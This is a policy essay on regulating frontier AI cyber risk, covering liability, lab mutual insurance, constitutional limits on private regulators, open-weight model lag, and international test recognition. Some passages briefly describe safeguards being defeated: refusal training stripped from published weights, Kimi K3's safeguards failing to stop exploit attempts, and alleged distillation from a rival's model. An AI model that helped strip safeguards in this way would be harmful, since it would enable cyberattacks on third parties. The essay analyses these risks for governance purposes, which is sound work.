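Even without a new law, a failed test could help the victim of a cyberattack win damages from the model's developer. In a negligence suit, the victim has to prove that the developer did not take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. A jury can compare the developer's conduct with a widely accepted standard, and a failed test is evidence that the developer knew about the danger. Causation would be harder to prove, because the developer would blame the criminal who used its model and might argue that another company's model would have worked just as well.

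Liability also gives developers a reason to avoid voluntary tests, since a company that never takes one has no failure on its record. A legislature can counter this by rewarding companies that seek certification. Connecticut enacted a law in spring 2026 that lets a state department approve up to five private certifiers in a pilot programme. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says these certificates would help a developer in court without fully protecting it, but objects that developers typically choose and pay their certifiers in schemes like this one.

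### A mutual insurer for AI companies

Insurers can enforce a voluntary standard by charging more to anyone who ignores it. In the United States, a model building code has no legal force until a state or local government adopts it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that governments nearly always adopt these codes, because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces them and set prices accordingly. But commercial insurers have been withdrawing from AI risks.

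In a September 2026 Lawfare article, Cristian Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani proposed that frontier AI companies insure one another. They think existing liability law is inadequate because courts are slow and most cases are settled by lawyers without an expert investigation of what went wrong. All three have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

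A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders. The labs would pay premiums into a common fund, which would compensate the victims of covered incidents. The mutual would set safety standards and enforce them on its members, much as the nuclear operators' insurer takes INPO's ratings into account. Members would review each incident so that other labs could avoid repeating it. The mutual would also pool money for safety research that no lab wanted to pay for alone.

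Fire insurance is an encouraging precedent. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Benjamin Franklin founded America's first mutual fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752, and that it encouraged people to build in brick and improved firefighters' equipment. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout uses the example of a fire-resistant house to explain why an insurer may invest in safety when its customers do not. The house also protects the houses next door, but its owner gains nothing from that, while an insurer that covers the whole street pays fewer claims.

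### When the damage is larger than the fund

A cyberattack could cause more damage than a mutual could ever pay for, which weakens the effect of its premiums. If administrative costs are ignored, a fair annual premium is:

$$\text{premium} = p \times \min(L, K)$$

Here *p* is the chance of a disaster in a given year, *L* is the damage it would cause, and *K* is the most the insurer can pay. Suppose a lab's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the mutual can pay at most $10 billion. The annual premium is $100 million. Halving the risk would save the lab $50 million a year in premiums and spare the public an average of $500 million a year in damage. A safeguard that halves the risk and costs $200 million a year would therefore be well worth having, but the lab would lose $150 million a year by adopting it.

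For a $5 billion loss, which the mutual could pay in full, the lab's saving would equal the full public benefit. Premiums could therefore affect how labs deal with medium-sized incidents, such as an agent breaking into another company, more than how they deal with catastrophes.

The mutual could raise its limit by requiring members to promise extra money after a disaster. If five labs each promised another $10 billion, the mutual could pay $60 billion. Halving the risk would then save the careless lab $100 million a year, half in premiums and half in its expected share of the extra payments. That is still less than the safeguard costs, but the other four labs would save $200 million between them. The members together would therefore gain by making the safeguard a condition of cover, so the mutual's power to set conditions matters more than its prices.

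This only works if the labs can keep their promises. A disaster large enough to exhaust the fund might also bankrupt the lab that caused it and drive investors away from the others. The labs would also have trouble estimating *p*, because no such disaster has happened yet and so there is no data. Since the labs build similar products, a single jailbreak could cause claims against several of them at once.

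Several proposals try to make more money available. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a regime in which AI companies would share liability, giving each a reason to monitor its rivals. Many of America's largest law firms already insure one another through mutuals even though they compete. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes federal reinsurance for the largest losses, above compulsory private insurance and an industry pool. Federal reinsurance would help compensate victims, but it would weaken the labs' reasons to be careful unless the government charged riskier labs more for it.

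A lab whose model failed a test could also leave a voluntary mutual. Compulsory insurance would prevent this, and nearly every US state already requires car owners to have it. The AI Frontiers essay that criticised Connecticut's certifiers notes that car insurers fund honest safety ratings because they pay for the crashes. But drivers can choose among many insurers. If labs needed insurance to release a model and a mutual was the only seller, a company owned by a lab's rivals would decide whether that lab could do business.

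### Refusing to buy

The US government can refuse to buy a model that has not met a standard, often without a new law. It already requires many suppliers of encryption products to get a certificate. In 2025 it also required the language models it buys to show "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality, according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*. A hacking test would be a more measurable condition than either.

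Procurement can also turn a private standard into a legal duty. If a supplier knowingly and falsely claims to meet a condition, the government can sue under the False Claims Act and recover three times its losses. A whistleblower inside the company can start the case and keep part of the money.

A developer that openly failed the test would lose federal sales but could keep selling to everyone else. It might accept that loss if the government were a small customer. The government may also be tempted to make exceptions, because a military or intelligence agency might want a model that is unusually good at hacking.

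Private customers could write a standard into their contracts too, and a large bank has enough buying power to insist on seeing test results. But customers mostly want protection for themselves. A company may not object to a model that can break into other people's networks, and the owners of those networks have no say in the purchase.

### When a private body may use public power

None of these routes would reliably stop a developer determined to release a dangerous model. A compulsory test could, but a private body that ran one would be using power that the US Constitution gives to the government. The Washington Examiner calls the step from voluntary to compulsory membership the "constitutional hinge".

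A private body can exercise government power in the United States only if it is subordinate to an agency that supervises it. Courts call this rule the private nondelegation doctrine and have drawn it from two Supreme Court cases about coal. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let the producers of most of the coal agree with miners' representatives on maximum hours and minimum wages that would bind the rest of the industry. In 1940 it upheld a law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

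Frazier applies this rule to AI in *Move Fast and Delegate Things* (2026). According to the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, in *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts that there is a serious case for relying on private experts, because labs know more about AI than the government does, official procedures are slow, and other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than one that the US government runs alone. But he warns that if an agency supervises the private body closely enough to satisfy the courts, the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid may return.

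### The racehorse cases

The most important recent test of the doctrine concerns horse racing. In 2020 Congress gave a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The rules needed the FTC's approval, but the FTC could reject them only if they were inconsistent with the law. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's views.

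In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held this arrangement unconstitutional. Congress responded by letting the FTC repeal, add to or change the Authority's rules, copying this power from the law that governs the SEC and FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended law accept the rulemaking arrangement, according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

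The courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate people, demand records, search property, impose fines and seek injunctions without asking the FTC first. On 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that this breaks the rule. The FTC can overturn a penalty later, but the penalty normally applies in the meantime, and many people settle before the FTC sees the case. The court compared the Authority to car enthusiasts whom a city allows to stop and ticket speeding drivers. The enthusiasts would be enforcing the law even if the police reviewed the fines afterwards.

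The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion, most recently in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC could use its new power over the rules to control enforcement, for example by forbidding overbroad demands for records. The Fifth Circuit answered that Congress had given the enforcement powers to the Authority by statute, and that an agency could not rearrange them by regulation. Congress could avoid this dispute by writing the agency's control over enforcement into an AI law.

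In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Oklahoma and other challengers asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The Authority completed its response on 28 August, according to its *Certificate of Compliance* (2026). The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, so the Authority continued to operate in most of the country.

In April 2026 a federal district court rejected the racing Authority's practice of basing its fees on prize money, after the racetrack company Churchill Downs challenged a bill of about $2 million. An AI body that charged developers by revenue would need to explain why its formula was fair.

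### Why FINRA has survived so far

FINRA has done better in court, partly because the SEC has more control over it. The Fifth Circuit noted that the SEC can investigate and punish brokers itself, take away FINRA's power to enforce rules, remove its board members for cause, or end its role. Only the SEC can bring civil suits to enforce the securities laws. The court did not decide whether this is enough to make FINRA constitutional, because nobody had asked it to.

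Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA tried to expel through a fast-track process, challenged FINRA's authority as unconstitutional. FINRA had accused Alpine of more than 35,000 violations of an order to stop overcharging customers. After an appeals court ruled in 2024 that the SEC probably had to review such an expulsion before it took effect, FINRA changed its rules to require this. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025 (Venable, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025). District Judge Beryl Howell then dismissed the whole lawsuit, finding that FINRA is subordinate to the SEC. Outside lawyers still think narrower challenges could succeed (AltsWire, *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*).

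Alpine had also argued that FINRA was really part of the government, and that its leaders therefore needed a government appointment. Challengers often make both arguments because a court that rejects one may accept the other. *Between Contract and Command* (2026), a law-review article, examines both, along with the right to a jury trial. That right became more important in 2024, when the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury to seek fines for securities fraud. Howell rejected Alpine's jury claim, but an AI body that imposed large fines would probably face the same claim.

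The appointments argument complicates the proposal to have an outside authority choose an AI body's independent members. If Congress creates the body and the government can choose most of its board, courts may treat it as a government agency. That need not be a problem, since the Supreme Court allowed the SEC to appoint the board that oversees auditors, as long as the SEC could also remove the board's members freely. Congress would have to decide whether the AI body is private or part of the government, and follow the rules for that model.

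### Which designs look safest

In the safest design, private experts test models and a public official decides whether to stop a release. Frazier recommends roughly this division. He would leave research, testing and audits to private organisations, which could also issue provisional certificates. An agency would make, or at least review before they took effect, any decisions to force a company to disclose information, punish it or keep its model off the market.

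| Design | What the private body would decide | Constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|
| SAFA, as reported | Standards for companies that agree to follow them | Very low, because no law makes anyone obey |
| Amodei's regulator | Test results, if the government uses private testers | Low, because the government decides whether to block a release |
| Cantwell's framework | Whether a developer meets federal requirements | Low if an agency acts on the audit; higher if a failed audit blocks a release automatically |
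| Hassabis's body, once compulsory | Whether a model passes | High unless an agency reviews each refusal before it takes effect |
| White House draft | Not reported | Moderate if the SEC had the powers it has over FINRA |
| Compulsory cover from a single mutual | Whether a lab can get insurance | Probably high, because rivals would control access to the market |

Amodei's plan is the safest of those that could stop a release, and Hassabis could adopt the same safeguard. When a model failed, his Standards Body would send its results and a recommendation to a federal agency. The agency would have, say, five working days to issue an order, and only the agency could go to court to enforce it. Congress would also let the agency change the body's rules or replace the body. The body could get access to models through contracts with the labs, so it would have less need to compel evidence.

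The agency would not have to repeat every test. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a system in which a private administrator calculates how much telephone companies owe to a federal fund, because the Federal Communications Commission can review and change the figures before they take effect. But the Court described the administrator as "just doing arithmetic". Deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release involves judgement, so the agency would need enough experts of its own to question a recommendation and sometimes reject it.

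## Open-weight models and acceptance in other countries

An American agency could order OpenAI to hold back a model, but it has no such power over Moonshot in Beijing. Moonshot and other Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so a criminal whom an American company turns away can download one of theirs. How much a US standards body can achieve therefore depends on how far the downloadable models lag behind and whether other countries accept its results.

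### Why nobody can recall a published model

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and answers requests over the internet. An open-weight developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, modify it and pass it on. This benefits users such as hospitals, which can use the model without sending patients' data to anyone and without the risk that a supplier will change or withdraw it once staff rely on it.

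Publishing a model's weights ends most of the developer's control over it. OpenAI or Anthropic can watch for suspicious requests, ban a customer, add a filter after a jailbreak, or switch a model off, as Anthropic did in June. None of this works on a copy that runs on someone else's machine. Refusal training stays in the published weights, but users can often train it away. AISI therefore warns that publishing a model with strong hacking skills creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

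Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a network. Neither institute had the power to delay the release, and Moonshot published the weights under a licence that lets people modify and redistribute the model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

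Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, so most users have to rent computers to run it. A standards body could ask American hosting companies to watch for attacks carried out with such models. However, criminals could use hosts abroad, and smaller models will probably become as capable later.

### How far behind the open models are

In July 2026 AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and on simulated network attacks such as The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a company. It then looked for closed models with similar results and compared the release dates.

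| Open-weight model | Result on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's model, which was more than seven months behind on the long attack. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has only a few of them, and because a model that stalls may have lost track of its plan rather than lacked the hacking skill. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The closed models in the comparison came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the estimate cannot show how soon an open model will match those two.

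Low prices partly make up for the lag. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's, although repetition does not help with a step the model cannot do at all.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with the best American models on The Last Ones but not on ExploitBench. On The Last Ones, it completed 17 steps on average, about as many as Opus 4.6, which was five months older. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, three months after UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had done so. On ExploitBench, UK AISI and CAISI found that it did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

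The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Moonshot could have copied much of Fable's programming skill but little of its hacking skill. The accusation is unproven, but if it is true, filters on closed models slow down imitators as well as criminals, which would be a good reason for a standards body to require them.

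### What a few months are worth to defenders

The lag gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers can download a similar model. Astra went on sale on 3 September 2026, so with a gap of four to seven months, an open model with the same hacking skill would appear between January and April 2027. These dates are rough, given the limits of AISI's estimate.

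The value of this time depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a patch exists from the start and the owners of vulnerable machines install it at a steady pace, so that half of the remaining machines are repaired every *h* months. After *t* months the share still exposed is:

$$\text{share exposed} = 2^{-t/h}$$

| Time to repair half the machines | Exposed after 4 months | After 5 months | After 7 months |
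|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 31% | 20% |
| 6 months | 63% | 56% | 45% |
| 12 months | 79% | 75% | 67% |

A fifth month helps most when owners take about three months to repair half the machines. It helps less if they work faster, because they have nearly finished by then, or slower, because they have hardly started. The real figures are probably worse, because someone first has to find the flaw and write the patch, and some old industrial equipment never gets one.

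Pre-release review helps defenders prepare only if some of them receive the model during the review, or if the open model's developer needs the closed model's answers and so has to wait too. Otherwise, it reduces the time they have. Suppose a closed model is ready in January and an equally capable open model will appear in June regardless. Defenders have five months to prepare if they get the closed model at once, but four if only the testers can use it during a 30-day review. The June executive order gives trusted partners access only after the government has had its turn, which is the wrong way round for defence.

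Open models also limit how much safeguards on closed models can achieve. Once an open model is as good at hacking as a closed one, filters on the closed model mainly inconvenience defenders who obey the rules. A standards body should therefore test the best open models regularly and reserve its strictest limits for closed models that are better at hacking.

Defenders may already be short of time. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). Some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI, and Burnham gave no breakdown.

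### Why allies may distrust an American body

To accept SAFA's results, a foreign government would have to trust three American companies it has little power over to judge products that its hospitals and banks use. US government oversight would only partly reassure it. The Commerce Department's order in June cut off allies' citizens along with everyone else's, so an ally might reasonably worry that a US body would share its findings late or only when doing so suited American policy.

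Foreign testers also depend on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the British institute in September, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. But the British institute is better funded than CAISI, so an ally might well prefer its results. CAISI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

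Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members combine their bargaining power. Their commentary, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), proposes that these countries admit a company to their markets only if it accepts pre-release tests and independent audits. This could work well on companies that need foreign customers, but it would have less effect on a developer that gives its model away. The American government could also still forbid a company from handing over a model for testing.

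### The EU's power over general-purpose models

European Union law already includes such a condition. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it from the European market. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

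The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the largest fine under New York's RAISE Act. A company that sells in Europe therefore risks a larger fine from the Commission than from any American state. A pass from SAFA could serve as evidence in a European case, but the Commission would not have to accept it.

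These powers are much weaker against open weights. The Commission could order a developer to stop distributing a model's weights in Europe, but it could not retrieve copies that had already been downloaded. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) identified this loss of control as a significant gap in the AI Act and its code of practice, and proposed controlling specific dangerous capabilities instead of whole models. That would leave many harmless uses unrestricted. Hacking ability may be difficult to control separately, though, because Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests that it comes largely from programming ability.

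### The Paris call and its missing signatures

On 9 November 2026 President Macron brought together about 50 politicians, researchers and company heads, mostly by video. The meeting produced the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating models, particularly for risks of cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository. Developers also promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to build in ways to shut the models down.

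The public repository is the most useful idea, because it would let outsiders compare models and notice when two testers disagreed. But the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, 2026).

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the call, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere, according to BetaKit. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. So only two of SAFA's three founders have accepted a common international framework. Britain and Japan attended the talks but did not sign, and the EU had no official representative there, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The call therefore lacks the support of the governments of the two countries that build the leading models, and of the EU, the regulator with the strongest legal powers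 over them.

### China's organisation and Britain's G20 plan

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised sharing technology with poorer countries more than testing models before release, which makes it attractive to governments that feel left out of American plans. A Chinese state broadcaster's social media account has accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, and criticised Anthropic for denying China its most powerful models (Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*). Chinese developers are unlikely to submit to an American body while their government takes this view, and only that government can make Moonshot or DeepSeek wait before publishing weights.

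Burnham wants to bring both countries into one agreement. Britain is taking over the G20 presidency from the United States, and he hopes G20 leaders will sign a "Manchester compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. He proposes human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on companies, and public benefit. IBTimes UK reports that the British institute is expected to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

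Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China on board. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and all the G20 countries have endorsed the non-binding American "Carolina Principles", which urge governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Burnham could work within these principles by asking for common tests that existing institutes would run. If that failed, Britain could start with willing countries, an approach a senior figure familiar with the government's discussions described to Politico (Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*). This approach would leave out the developers who worry defenders most.

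### Accepting another country's test results

Countries could cooperate without a new regulator by recognising one another's tests. More than 30 countries do this for security products under the Common Criteria arrangement. A firewall maker with a German certificate does not need a second evaluation to sell in Japan or Canada. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them, and experts from other countries periodically check how each issuing authority works.

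The members limited this trust in 2014. They now fully recognise a certificate only if the laboratory used requirements that the members wrote together for that type of product, or examined the product at one of the lower levels of detail. Deeper evaluations depend more on a laboratory's judgement, so their results are harder to compare. A member can also refuse a certificate on national security grounds.

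An AI version would need equally strict agreement on method. The institutes would have to use the same tools, token limit, number of attempts and scoring, with the filters off. They would also have to test the same model separately from time to time to check that their results matched, and they would need held-out tests of equal difficulty. Sharing one secret set of tests among 30 countries would almost guarantee a leak, so each institute might keep most of its tasks secret and share only enough to put the scores on a common scale.

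Governments would find it easier to accept each other's test results than each other's decisions about release. Suppose British testers found that a model broke into a hardened network in 12 of 40 attempts. Canada could accept that figure without repeating the test but still limit the model to vetted defenders, even if Britain allowed a wider release. Importing countries would have to stop accepting a result once the developer trained the model further, and they would need access to the records behind any disputed score.

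Britain and Canada have taken a first step with a renewed partnership that includes work on compatible AI security standards "to enable recognition", according to the government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. The joint report on Kimi K3 shows that British and American testers can also agree on a method. But government agencies run the Common Criteria arrangement and vouch for their national schemes. In a similar arrangement, SAFA would need CAISI or another agency to vouch for it, which is hard to reconcile with its founders' plan to work without government oversight.

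### Why nuclear inspection is a poor model

Altman's suggestion of something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) goes further than mutual recognition, because the agency's inspectors can enter a country's nuclear sites. Their basic method is bookkeeping. For each site they calculate the material unaccounted for:

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{received}) - (\text{shipped} + \text{closing stock})$$

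If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find 82 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is about the amount the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Inspectors have to allow for measurement error, but the method works because plutonium cannot be in two places at once.

Counting AI models would not reveal a theft, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. After an open-weight release, nobody knows how many copies exist. An AI agency could instead count advanced chips and inspect large data centres, which might reveal an undeclared training run. It would not find a criminal running a downloaded model, because an attack like The Last Ones needs only a few dollars' worth of rented computing.

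Nuclear inspections are also a less encouraging political precedent than the comparison suggests. The treaty behind most of them does not require the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, to accept full inspections. An AI agency with the same exemption would leave out most of the leading developers. The treaty also took effect only in 1970, 13 years after the nuclear agency was founded.

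Some of the IAEA's lesser-known work would transfer better to AI. The agency writes safety standards for nuclear plants and, when a government invites it, sends foreign experts to review how a plant operates. An AI agency could send similar teams to check how a lab contains its agents during tests or protects its model weights. These reviews would not require counting copies of a model, and they would be most valuable before a developer publishes any weights.
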